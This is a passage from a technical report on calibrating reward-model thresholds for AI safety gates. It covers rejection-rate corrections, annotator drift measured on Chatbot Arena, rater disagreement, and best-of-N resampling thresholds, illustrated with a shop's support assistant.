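None of these corrections works without the real rejection rate. Heckman and Todd point out that researchers can't apply Manski and Lerman's method when the weights are unknown and the data don't reveal them. Anyone who downloads a public dataset has this problem if its creators removed some of the rejections without saying how many there were. A rough figure still helps. Zelig, another statistics package, lets users enter a range for the real share. If the shop knew only that its rejection rate was between 5% and 10%, the correction for its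 balanced data would be between 2.9 and 2.2. A reply with a corrected score above 0.7 at the 5% rate would still score above zero at 10%, so it would be safely acceptable as far as sampling is concerned.

### Reading a rejection rate

Rho and Lee use the real rejection rate to diagnose the generator, the language model that writes the candidate responses. If annotators reject every response very often, the generator frequently can't produce anything acceptable, and the developer should improve it, for instance by fine-tuning it on good examples. If they hardly ever do, the generator is already strong, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

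A high rejection rate can also come from strict instructions, unusually difficult prompts, or a screen that shows annotators one reply where another team's shows four. A developer should rule these out before retraining the generator. An average rate of 10% might mean that every prompt has a 10% chance of having all its replies rejected, or that annotators always reject every reply to one prompt in ten. In the second case, the shop may only need to add a missing page to its returns policy.

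The advice about low rates suits a developer who only wants to rank replies, but for a safety gate, even rare failures matter. If the support assistant handles 100,000 chats a month and 1% of its replies are unacceptable, 1,000 customers get a bad answer, and a Bradley–Terry model doesn't identify which ones. The main difficulty with a low rejection rate is that it makes the estimate of the zero imprecise. With 1,000 comparisons and a 10% rejection rate, the standard error of the overall log-odds is about 0.1. At 1%, there are only ten rejections, and the standard error is about 0.3.

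The rejection rate depends on which generator wrote the replies. Rho and Lee's model assigns a reward to a prompt and a reply, so a reply's score should be the same whichever generator wrote it. But a better generator writes more replies with high scores, so the rejection rate falls. A developer who corrects for balanced data therefore needs the rejection rate for that dataset's replies before balancing. Suppose annotators rejected 40% of the old generator's pairs, and the developer balanced the data to 50%. The right correction is 0.4. Using the new generator's rate of 10% would give a correction of 2.2 and make every score 1.8 too high.

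The learned scores may also be less accurate for a new generator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that reinforcement learning shifts the distribution of rewards and invalidates a calibration fitted on an earlier version of the language model. One likely reason is that training reinforces replies the reward model overrates, so they become more common. Separately, annotators' standards can change.

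### Turning choices into test labels

Rho and Lee test the zero by converting held-out comparisons into the labels described earlier. They label a chosen response positive and every response in a rejected set negative, and leave a response that lost to another unlabeled.

Leaving the losers unlabelled has a statistical justification. Under the multinomial logit, when response $i$ receives a label, that label is positive with probability $e^{R_i}/(1+e^{R_i})$, or $\sigma(R_i)$, just as if annotators had seen the response alone. This would no longer hold if the developer labelled the losers unacceptable.

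The reward model counts as approving a response when it scores above zero. Rho and Lee then calculate three measures:

- Precision is the share of approved responses that have a positive label. A low value means that approval isn't trustworthy.
- Recall is the share of responses with a positive label that the reward model approves. A low value means that it withholds many good replies.
- The false positive rate is the share of responses with a negative label that the reward model approves. It measures how many bad replies get through.

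The conversion changes the mix of labels. In the shop's 1,000 pairs, 900 acceptances give 900 positives, but 100 rejections give 200 negatives, so 18% of the labels are negative. With four replies on each screen and the same rejection rate, 31% of the labels would be negative. Precision depends on this mix, so precision on the test set isn't what customers would experience.

The labels are also noisy, as Rho and Lee acknowledge. They want to know whether a response's true reward is above zero, but they observe only one annotator's choice. If two replies both have a reward of −1, both are unacceptable by Rho and Lee's definition, but annotators reject the pair only 58% of the time. In the other 42% of cases, the conversion labels one of them acceptable.

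Even a perfect reward model would therefore get a mediocre result. Suppose it correctly scores 100 pairs in which both replies have a reward of 1 and 100 in which both have a reward of −1.

| | Positive label | Negative label |
|---|---|---|
| Replies at 1, which the reward model approves | 84 | 31 |
| Replies at −1, which it doesn't approve | 42 | 115 |

Its precision is 73%, its recall 67% and its false positive rate 21%. Because noise makes 100% precision and recall unattainable, a developer learns more by comparing these figures with the best result the noise allows, which can be estimated by simulating choices from the fitted scores.

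A developer can approximate the true reward better by collecting several judgements per comparison. Rho and Lee call a single choice the best available approximation, but that holds only for data with one judgement per comparison. If five people independently judge a reply with a reward of 1, the majority accepts it 88% of the time, compared with 73% for one person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends having the same person repeat ratings to measure how inconsistent annotators are, including on clear cases where any attentive person should agree. If annotators accept a reply 73% of the time, a second answer will differ from the first about 39% of the time if each of them wavers, but hardly ever if they have firm, differing standards.

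### Calibrated at what?

Some recent papers that report well-calibrated reward models test a different kind of calibration from the one a pass mark needs. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on real conversations with users. It uses the gap between two responses' scores as a measure of confidence and checks how often the higher-scoring response was the better one. Accuracy rose to 87% on the half of the pairs with the largest gaps. The gap is useful for deciding when to trust a ranking, but it can be large even when both responses are terrible.

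*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) turns reward models' scores for four responses into a probability that each is the best, then measures how far these probabilities are from the actual frequencies. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Here too, adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change the probabilities, so this test can't detect a misplaced zero. Benchmarks that count only correct rankings can't detect one either, so the shop's balanced reward model would pass them.

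*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) comes closer to measuring absolute quality. It describes a language model that judges two responses by giving each a helpfulness score and then picking a winner. Training rewards the judge for picking the correct winner and penalises scores far from the reference scores, so adding a constant to both scores would lower its reward. The developer would still have to decide how high a response must score to be sent.

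Some systems avoid that decision by choosing how often to withhold an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which studies language models that can abandon an answer partway through, sets its cutoff to produce a chosen abstention rate. Its theory calls for a cutoff on the true expected reward, and how closely the practical cutoff matches that one depends on how well calibrated the reward estimates are. Similarly, a shop that always withholds the lowest-scoring 10% of replies controls its workload but not the quality of the replies it sends.

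### Stronger checks

The two checks below are the author's suggestions and not part of Rho and Lee's procedure.

A developer can first put the learned scores into the basic model's formula for rejection, and compare the predicted rates with the observed ones on held-out comparisons. The overall average is a weak test. If the network can move all its scores up or down together, maximum likelihood makes the average prediction match the observed rate in the training data. The comparison should therefore be by type of prompt. Suppose the results for pairs are:

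| Type of question | Comparisons | Predicted rejections | Observed rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | 500 | 20% | 32% |
| Delivery | 500 | 20% | 8% |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |

The overall rate is exactly right, but the reward model scores replies about returns too high and replies about delivery too low. The standard error of the 32% is about 2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch. The scores for returns replies are about 0.6 too high in log-odds, which is enough for some replies with wrong deadlines to be accepted.

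The developer should also compare screens with different numbers of candidates, assigning the number at random so that the prompts are similar. For four replies that all score 0, the basic model predicts a rejection rate of 20%. If annotators rejected 33% of such screens, that would suggest that the replies share much of their noise, and that the developer needs the nested logit or a better filter for near-duplicates.

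The second check uses fresh labels from annotators who see each reply alone. The developer groups the replies by their learned score, $\hat R$, and compares the share that annotators accept in each group with $\sigma(\hat R)$. The sample should include replies that the live system would send, since best-of-N tends to select replies that the reward model overrates. People may judge a reply more harshly when they see it alone, so the developer should also compare these labels with choices from pairs before moving the zero.

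Platt scaling, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes for ordinary reward models, summarises the result in two numbers, $a$ and $b$, by fitting the probability of acceptance as $\sigma(a\hat R + b)$. If the scores are right, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0. For the shop's balanced reward model, $b$ would be 2.2, so fitting $b$ to fresh labels can recover the missing correction even when nobody recorded the real rejection rate. About 400 labels on replies with an acceptance rate near 50% would be enough to estimate $b$ to within about 0.2.

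A few hundred labels can locate the zero after training, but a reject-all option is still useful when the zero varies between prompts. One constant is enough for the balanced reward model because every score moved by the same amount. A Bradley–Terry model's offset can differ from prompt to prompt, and according to the guide, a single fit can't capture these differences without separate calibration sets for different kinds of prompt. A shop whose customers ask only about returns and delivery could reasonably collect two such sets and keep its ordinary reward model. A general-purpose chatbot would need far more of them, whereas training on rejections lets the network learn from the prompts themselves how the zero varies.

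## Keeping the threshold valid across time and people

Fresh labels can locate the zero for the annotators who supplied them, at the time of labeling. The same people may expect more from a reply a year later, and another team may never have shared their standard. In either case, the zero is wrong even if the developer sampled everything correctly.

### Harsher votes on unchanged models

The best evidence that standards change comes from Chatbot Arena, where Chen and colleagues tracked votes on language models that stayed the same. They kept models with published weights and dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, but excluded names like gemini-pro, which can point to a new model without notice. Their data covered 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024.

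Simply comparing "both bad" votes from month to month would mislead, because Arena kept adding better models. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each pair its own baseline, which statisticians call a fixed effect:

$$\text{BothBad} = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months} + \text{error}.$$

The baseline $\alpha$ accounts for how good the two models are, so $\beta$ measures only how votes on the same two models change over time. The share of "both bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). In 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month.

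Most pairs stayed on the site for only a few months, so this trend comes from many short, overlapping periods. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024, so their early and late votes can be compared directly, without a regression. The share of "both bad" votes rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The late votes came 5.3 months after the early ones on average.

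The ranking of the models was much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that had a winner, and its share changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). In 2023 its share had fallen by up to 9.4 points, though there were few votes. A developer can probably pool recent comparisons from different months to learn a ranking, but pooling the rejections would mix different standards.

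Rising standards can also hide progress from a developer who tracks only the rejection rate. By Arena's ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

### Other explanations for the rise

Votes on a fixed pair could also become harsher because people ask harder questions, a company changes how it runs a model, Arena redesigns its page, or stricter voters replace the old ones. Chen and colleagues checked each possibility.

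| Possible cause | Check | Rise in "both bad" votes, points a month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Controls for language, difficulty tags and conversation length | 1.57 |
| Harder prompts | Only easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Changes in how companies run the models | Only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
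| Changes to the voting page | Only the trend between page updates | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different voters | Each voter compared with themselves | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Each voter compared with themselves on the same pair | 2.30 |

The check on prompts is the weakest. The public log contains no prompt text, only labels such as language and difficulty, and these explain about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that selection on unrecorded features would have to be 36 times as strong as selection on the recorded ones to account for the whole rise. But that figure assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation. If it could explain 10%, the figure drops to 2.7. Harder prompts could therefore account for part of the rise, although it also appeared on easy prompts and in each of the seven most common languages.

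Arena identifies voters by network address, and the comparison within voters covers 24,508 addresses with votes spanning at least a month. An office or a university may share one address, so some of these comparisons probably involve different people. Newcomers also became stricter over time. The chance that a voter's first vote was "both bad" rose by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived, so replacing annotators regularly might not keep the standard constant.

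Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make voters harsher in the next. Their standards seem to build up slowly, so reordering the annotators' queue probably won't prevent the drift.

A voter can become harder to please by wanting more from an answer or by noticing more of its faults, and Chen and colleagues can't separate the two. The difference matters because a reward model can correct for a higher threshold with a single constant, since every reply's normalised reward falls by the same amount. That doesn't work for closer scrutiny, which lowers the reward of flawed replies only. For example, if annotators start checking the returns policy of the 14-day shop, the reply "60 days" loses support but "14 days" doesn't. Voters who notice more faults should also get better at picking the stronger model. They didn't in 2024, which slightly favours the higher threshold as the explanation.

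The Arena log also ends in August 2024, and its voters are volunteers with no written standard. Paid annotators with clear instructions may drift less, but a developer would have to measure that.

### The drift in reward units

The author's calculation below converts the change in the fourteen pairs to the reward scale. It assumes that the basic choice model holds, that voters are identical, and that the rise comes entirely from the threshold.

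In that model, the odds that a voter accepts at least one answer are $\sum_j e^{R_j}$. If the threshold rises by $d$, every reward falls by $d$ and the odds shrink by a factor of $e^{d}$. The threshold therefore rose by the change in the log-odds of rejection:

$$d = \log\frac{0.233}{0.767} - \log\frac{0.155}{0.845} \approx -1.19 + 1.70 \approx 0.5 .$$

That is about 0.1 a month over 5.3 months. The tie model and the nested logit give the same result because lowering all the scores together changes the odds of rejection equally in both.

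A shift of 0.5 matters most for borderline replies. If a reply's reward drops from 0.3 to −0.2, the share of people who would accept it on its own falls from 57% to 45%. A safety gate that still used the old scores would keep sending it.

A single threshold shift for all replies is only an approximation. The share of "both bad" votes rose by 1.63 percentage points a month for the weakest third of pairs and by 1.75 for the strongest third, or roughly 0.10 and 0.14 a month in log-odds. If one threshold had risen for everybody, the share should have grown by fewer points on strong pairs, which receive fewer of these votes to begin with. People's demands may have risen faster for good answers, or the difference may arise because Arena showed the pairs at different times.

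### Re-anchoring with fixed references

A developer can measure drift by asking annotators to judge the same material again. The procedure has four steps.

1. Save a set of prompts and replies exactly as they are. The set should cover each main type of question and include plenty of borderline replies, since even a lenient annotator rejects a terrible one.
2. Mix these references into the annotators' normal work in every period, unmarked, with the same instructions and the same number of replies per screen. Replace a few at a time, so that people don't start to recognise them.
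3. Compare each reference's rejection rate with its own earlier rate, and average the changes. The result is the period effect.
4. Subtract the period effect from the new judgements.

Chen and colleagues tested this using unchanged models as references. For each of eighteen models, they estimated the monthly effects from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted those effects from the votes on the model's own pairs. The average trend fell from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. The correction reduced the number of models that appeared to be getting worse from seventeen to three, and one model appeared to improve after it.

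This shows that the drift was mostly common to all the models, but not that voters caused it, because a general shift towards harder prompts would cancel in the same way. Even an unchanged model answers new questions every month, so Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter anchor of fixed prompts with fixed answers, which the steps above use.

For a reward model, the subtraction should use log-odds instead of percentage points. Suppose annotators reject 20% of the reference screens in January and 29% in June. Subtracting nine points from every June rate would turn a pair's 3% rejection rate into −6%, which is impossible. In log-odds the shift is 0.49, and subtracting it turns 3% into 1.9%.

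The developer can include this shift in training by giving each period its own offset, $d_t$:

$$P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d_t}\sum_j e^{R_j}} .$$

The developer sets the offset to zero for the period whose standard the scores should follow. June's offset is 0.49 if that period is January, and January's is −0.49 if it is June. With this adjustment, old rejections remain useful whichever standard the developer picks.

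With 400 reference judgements in each period, the standard error of the shift is about 0.17, which is small enough to detect half a year of Arena's drift but not a single month of it. The developer should also spread the judgements over several weeks. When Chen and colleagues allowed for events that affect a whole week's votes, the standard error of their main estimate rose from 0.07 to 0.18.

### When to keep the drift

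Removing the drift is right when the developer wants to compare systems over time. If the shop wants to know whether June's support assistant is better than January's, both need the same pass mark. Otherwise the shop might undo a good update because its annotators had become stricter.

For the live safety gate, the current standard is usually better. Suppose that by June customers have grown used to assistants that look up their order and give the exact last day for a return. A bare "14 days" was fine in January, but many would now rather wait for a colleague. Correcting the scores back to January's standard would make the gate send them a reply they no longer want. Chen and colleagues make the same exception for needs that have genuinely risen, and recommend that platforms report both a current measure and one with a fixed standard.

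The shop can't tell from references alone whether its customers want more or its annotators are just tired of reading about headphones. It needs evidence from customers, such as how often they ask again after a borderline reply. If that rate hasn't changed while annotators reject more, the shop has reason to go back to the earlier zero.

Some references also go out of date. If the shop extends its returns window to 30 days, annotators should start rejecting the saved "14 days" reply, and those rejections don't measure strictness. The shop should retire that item before estimating the period effect.

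### Strict and lenient annotators

Annotators also differ from one another at any given time. Suppose half of the shop's annotators are strict and half are lenient, with thresholds three points apart. They all rank four replies in the same order, and each judges every reply on its own.

| Reply at the 14-day shop | Lenient group accepts | Strict group accepts | All annotators accept | Pooled reward |
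|---|---|---|---|---|
| "14 days, and please bring your receipt" | 99% | 82% | 90% | 2.2 |
| "14 days" | 90% | 32% | 61% | 0.5 |
| "About two weeks" | 68% | 10% | 39% | −0.5 |
| "60 days" | 18% | 1% | 10% | −2.2 |

A gate at the pooled zero is wrong for one group on each of the two middle replies. It sends "14 days", which two-thirds of the strict group would hold back, and withholds "About two weeks", which two-thirds of the lenient group would send. If the shop hires more lenient people until they make up 80% of the team, 56% of annotators accept "About two weeks" and the gate starts sending it, even though nobody's standard has changed.

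Large gaps between groups of raters do occur. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Among American raters, 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe. These figures give a gap of 1.4 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.6. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so its gap isn't typical.

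Disagreement about which response is better is different from disagreement about what is acceptable. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They significantly preferred opposite responses in only 11% and 15% of all pairs. Most disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. These figures show that tastes vary, but an annotator who prefers long responses and one who prefers short ones may be equally strict about what is acceptable.

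The way a developer combines the labels can hide either kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority votes and found that the models predicted a clear winner even where annotators had split. Training on every individual vote didn't solve this, because each response still got one score. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards for each response were better at separating the pairs annotators disagreed on from those they agreed on. A shop could likewise treat the middle two replies in the table as disputed and send them to a colleague.

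### Separate thresholds, random thresholds or a chosen standard

If the developer knows who belongs to which group, it can give each group its own threshold. The reward for group $g$ is then $\tilde R(x,y) - C_g(x)$, and the gate uses the threshold for the customer's group. This works well when the groups are meaningful in practice, such as trade buyers and private customers, and the live system can identify each customer's group.

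Demographic groups are a poor substitute for knowing the individual annotator. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, fitted models to eight safety datasets to estimate each rater's tendency to rate high or low. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained about 5% of the variance in these tendencies on average, and the rater's cultural region explained about the same share. If thresholds had a standard deviation of 1.5 and group membership explained 5% of their variance, the standard deviation within groups would still be 1.46.

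Groups can still matter a lot for particular content. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that annotation that ignored culture would wrongly label about 10% of the items as safe when people from some cultural background would find them unsafe. A single offset per group could miss these items, since a group that is lenient on average may be strict about one subject. The threshold then has to depend on both the group and the prompt, which requires far more data.

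The mixed logit needs no groups. It treats each annotator's extra strictness, $u$, as a random draw, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that the developer estimates:

$$P(\text{reject all}) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}\sum_j e^{R_j}}\right].$$

The average has no simple formula, so a computer draws many values of $u$, calculates the rejection rate for each, and takes the mean. For an annotator who answered 50 questions, it multiplies the probabilities of all 50 answers at the same $u$ before averaging. The repeated answers make it possible to distinguish an annotator who is always strict from one who was only temporarily strict.

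The model also accounts for some of the shared noise that the nested logit describes. In the example with two groups, annotators would reject 40% of pairs in which both replies have a pooled reward of 0, compared with 33% in the basic model. The drift calculation also assumed identical voters. If Arena voters' thresholds had a standard deviation of 1.5, each voter's threshold would have had to rise by about 0.67, instead of 0.5, to produce the same change in votes.

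To fit such a model, the developer has to record who gave each answer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that nobody can learn the average reward across users from anonymous preferences when users differ. An anonymous code for each annotator is enough if it stays the same across judgements.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) brought the mixed logit to language-model training, but its random term represents how sharply each person distinguishes two responses. That term multiplies the difference between the scores. Adding a constant to both scores still doesn't change the predicted preference, so the method can't locate an acceptability threshold.

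A developer can use a well-fitted mixed logit to estimate how many people each pass mark would satisfy, but still has to decide how many is enough and whether some people's standards should count for more.

That choice can change a large share of the verdicts. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), trust and safety experts called 30% of the 350 chatbot conversations unsafe when the crowd had called them safe, and 4% safe when the crowd had called them unsafe. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crowd raters, who report their own view of harm, from trained raters, who apply a prescribed guideline. Averaging crowd and expert ratings would produce a standard that neither group holds.

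For the support assistant, the shop could let trained staff decide whether a reply is accurate and let customers decide whether it is helpful enough. It would then need two scores, each with its own zero, and would send only replies that pass both. Pooling everyone's answers is also a choice about whose standards to use, but those standards then depend on who happened to apply for the annotation job.

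Fixed references help here too, because they show how strict each annotator is on the same material. They also help distinguish a strict annotator who rejects 60% of replies from one who rejects 60% at random, because the second rejects good and bad references equally often.

Developers who replace annotators with language models need this check too. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used 70 social media comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, to place nine language models on a human scale of strictness about hate speech. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. A fixed language model may not become stricter over time as Arena's voters did, but replacing it with a newer one could move the zero immediately, so developers should run the references through both models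 before switching.

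## Accepting, resampling or withholding outputs at inference time

Once the shop has tested the zero and decided whose standard it represents, it can use the reward model on live chats. Sending the best-of-N winner whenever its normalised reward is above zero gets less safe as the number of candidates, N, grows, even if the zero is exactly right.

### Why extra candidates weaken a zero threshold

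Suppose the support assistant's language model has no information about the 14-day policy, so every reply it writes gives a wrong deadline. The reward model scores nearly all of these replies below zero but gives 2% a positive score by mistake. With one candidate, the customer gets a wrong answer 2% of the time. With N candidates, the probability that at least one passes is $1-0.98^N$, which is 15% for eight candidates and 48% for 32. The reward model's error rate per reply is still 2%, but each extra candidate adds another chance of an error, and choosing the highest-scoring reply selects a wrongly accepted one whenever there is one.

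Rho and Lee argue that this happens on hard prompts in general, where the language model has only a small probability, $p_g$, of writing an acceptable reply. A false acceptance occurs when the highest-scoring candidate has a positive score but is unacceptable. Adding an unacceptable candidate never makes this less likely. If an unacceptable reply was already winning with a positive score, the new one can replace it only by scoring even higher, and if an acceptable reply was winning, the new one may beat it. On a hard prompt, nearly every extra candidate is unacceptable.

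The argument holds only if the candidates are independent and N isn't too large. Because $p_g$ is close to zero, Rho and Lee neglect the chance that an extra candidate is acceptable. Suppose 1% of replies are acceptable, an acceptable reply is always chosen over unacceptable ones, and 2% of unacceptable replies get positive scores. By the author's calculation, the probability of a false acceptance is then $0.99^N(1-0.98^N)$. It rises to 39% at about 55 candidates and then falls, because larger sets are more likely to contain an acceptable reply. If half of all replies are acceptable, it starts at 1% for one candidate and falls as N grows.

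A system that sends whichever reply passes first has a similar problem. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for it. Let $p$ be the share of replies that are acceptable, and suppose an acceptable reply passes with probability $t$ and an unacceptable one with probability $f$. Each candidate passes with probability $s = tp + f(1-p)$, and the probability of sending an acceptable reply within N candidates is

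$$\frac{tp}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big).$$

As N grows, the bracketed term approaches 1, but the fraction in front of it stays the same. That fraction is the share of passing replies that are acceptable, and it limits how often the system can be right. The table applies the formula to 32 candidates, with $t$ at 90% and $f$ at 2%.

| Share of replies that are acceptable | Sends an acceptable reply | Sends an unacceptable reply | Sends nothing |
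|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| 1% | 19% | 42% | 39% |
| 5% | 62% | 26% | 12% |
| 50% | 98% | 2% | 0% |

When only 1% of the generated replies are right, the system sends a wrong reply more than twice as often as a right one, even though the reward model rejects 98% of the wrong replies. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in programming tasks, where automatic tests decided which programs passed. Some weaker language models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

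False rejections do less damage than false acceptances. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that false rejections only slow the search, since the system can generate another reply, whereas false acceptances permanently limit precision. This holds only if the system can keep generating. With a fixed budget, a false rejection can leave the customer without a good reply that the system had already written.

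### The mini-N loop

Rho and Lee's method, "best of mini-N in-loop", splits a budget of $N$ replies into $L$ loops of $n$ replies each and checks after each loop.

1. Generate $n$ replies and score them.
2. Take the best reply so far, including those from earlier loops, and compare its score with the threshold for the number generated so far.
3. If the score is higher, send the reply and stop. Otherwise, run the next loop.
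4. If the budget runs out, return either the best reply or nothing.

When speed matters, Rho and Lee keep the threshold fixed at zero, so the system stops as soon as any reply counts as acceptable. On an easy question the first batch is nearly always enough, and the shop saves the rest of the budget. Because the system stops early, the customer may miss a better reply from a later batch. Rho and Lee suggest this setting for creative text or routine summaries, where a slightly poor result does little harm.

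For reliability, the threshold rises with the number of replies. In the experiment it was 0.260 after four replies, 0.380 after eight, 0.599 after 16 and 0.748 after 32. The simulated annotators' true rewards all lay between −1 and 1, so 0.748 is a demanding standard. This setting also lets the system return nothing if no reply meets the threshold, which is necessary for it to work as a safety gate. If it returned the best reply anyway, the customer would wait longer and still get the least bad answer.

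Suppose the shop's system can generate up to 32 replies in two batches of 16, and the best reply in the first batch scores 0.52. With the threshold fixed at zero, the system sends that reply at once. With the rising threshold, 0.52 is too low, so the system generates 16 more. If the best of those scores 0.70, it falls short of the second batch's threshold of 0.748 and the system sends nothing, although the same reply would have passed in the first batch.

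Iyengar's results also favour stricter thresholds when there are more attempts to choose from. In one test, software agents tried to fix bugs, and a language model estimated the probability that each fix worked. With one attempt per bug, requiring a probability of at least 0.5 reduced the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded correct fixes that had no replacement. Iyengar's planning method used no threshold for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Sending nothing counted as failure in this test, so a shop with a colleague on hand should probably use a stricter threshold for any number of attempts.

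### Setting the thresholds

Rho and Lee calibrated the rising thresholds only on hard prompts, where mistakes are most likely. To find hard prompts, they generated 150 replies to each of 500 prompts and counted how many the reward model scored above zero. They assumed that a reasonable language model should produce an acceptable reply at least 5% of the time, or 7.5 times in 150 on average. They classed a prompt as hard if a binomial test gave a probability below 0.01 of seeing a count that low when the true rate was 5%.

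The probability is 0.05% that no replies pass, 0.4% that at most one passes, and 1.8% that at most two pass. So a prompt counts as hard if zero or one of its 150 replies passes.

They then pool the scores of all replies to the hard prompts into one distribution. Write $F(r)$ for the share of these scores at or below $r$, so that $F(0)$ is the share that the reward model considers unacceptable. If N scores are independent draws from this distribution, all of them are at or below $r$ with probability $F(r)^N$. Rho and Lee choose the threshold $\tau_N$ that makes the best of N replies as likely to fail as a single reply is at zero:

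$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0).$$

If the solution is negative, they use zero instead, since a gate shouldn't pass replies that the reward model itself considers unacceptable.

$F(0)$ is lowest, at 149/150, when every hard prompt has exactly one passing reply. A single reply then passes 0.67% of the time, and that rate is the target for every N. The table shows why a fixed threshold of zero misses the target and how high the thresholds must be to meet it.

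| Replies generated | Chance that something scores above zero | Share of scores above $\tau_N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 1 in 150 |
| 8 | 5.2% | 1 in 1,200 |
| 16 | 10% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 32 | 19% | 1 in 4,800 |

The 0.67% target comes from the test's settings, not from a decision about tolerable risk. With 300 replies per prompt instead of 150, the same test would admit prompts with up to six passing replies, and the target could rise to 2%. If no reply to any hard prompt passes, $F(0)$ is 1 and the formula sets every threshold to zero, so the reliability setting would use the same thresholds as the speed setting. It therefore seems better to choose a tolerable risk and put it into the equation in place of $1-F(0)$.

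### The cost of checking repeatedly

The equation assumes a single check, but the loop checks after every batch, so the risks accumulate. Rho and Lee don't calculate the total risk, and the derivation here is original to this report.

Since the thresholds only rise, a reply that fails one check can't pass a later one. At check $l$, only the $n$ new replies matter, and they face the threshold for $nl$ replies, which satisfies $F(\tau_{nl}) = F(0)^{1/(nl)}$. The probability that none of them passes is

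$$F(\tau_{nl})^n = F(0)^{n/(nl)} = F(0)^{1/l}.$$

The batches are independent, so these probabilities multiply. Over the whole run, the probability that something passes is

$$1 - F(0)^{\,1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1L}.$$

The batch size has dropped out, and only the number of checks is left. With $F(0)$ = 149/150 and a budget of 32 replies, the results are:

| Rule | Chance that something passes |
|---|---|
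| One check, after all 32 replies | 0.67% |
| Rising thresholds, two checks | 1.0% |
| Rising thresholds, four checks | 1.4% |
| Rising thresholds, eight checks | 1.8% |
| $\tau_{32}$ at every check | 0.67% |
| Zero at every check | 19% |

Most of the protection remains, since 1.8% is still far below 19%. But an operator expecting a rate of 0.67% would see nearly three times as many replies pass on these prompts as expected.

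Using $\tau_{32}$ at every check restores the target. The same threshold then applies to all 32 replies, so the probability that none passes is $F(\tau_{32})^{32} = F(0)$, however often the system checks. The result also no longer depends on the order of the replies. But the system stops later and loses some good replies. Under the rising thresholds, it would have sent a reply that scored 0.65 in the first batch of 16. Now it goes on to the second batch, and the customer never sees that reply, even if nothing better turns up.

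Rising thresholds still have some merit. A prompt is more likely to be hard when a batch fails, so a reply that passes late deserves less trust than one that passes early. A developer can keep the rising pattern and meet the target by making all the thresholds stricter. For two checks, that means replacing $F(0)$ in Rho and Lee's equation with $F(0)^{1/1.5}$, because 1.5 is the sum of 1 and 1/2. The last threshold would then lie near the top 1 in 7,200 scores, which is even harder to estimate.

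Repeated checking is harmless for some kinds of score. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proves that a threshold on a probability keeps its guarantee at a random stopping point, if the probability is correct given everything generated so far. A reward score doesn't meet that condition because it doesn't account for how many replies were generated. The highest-scoring of 32 replies is more likely to have a score inflated by error than a single reply with the same score.

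### Where the calibration can fail

These percentages are only as reliable as $F$, which contains no human judgements. The reward model's scores determine which prompts count as hard, and its scores for those prompts then set the thresholds. The more often the reward model passes wrong replies to a prompt, the less likely that prompt is to enter the calibration set, so the set tends to exclude the prompts on which the gate is most dangerous. In the earlier example, where every reply is wrong and 2% pass by mistake, about three of 150 replies would pass, and the test would classify the prompt as hard only 20% of the time. If 5% passed by mistake, that figure would fall to 0.4%.

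The threshold for 32 replies also depends on very few scores. Even if all 500 prompts had been hard, only about 16 of the 75,000 scores would fall in the top 1 in 4,800. With 32 hard prompts, only about one would, so a single lucky reply could move the threshold a long way. A shop that would tolerate a 2% risk over 32 replies could use the top 1 in 1,600 instead, which it can estimate from a third as many scores.

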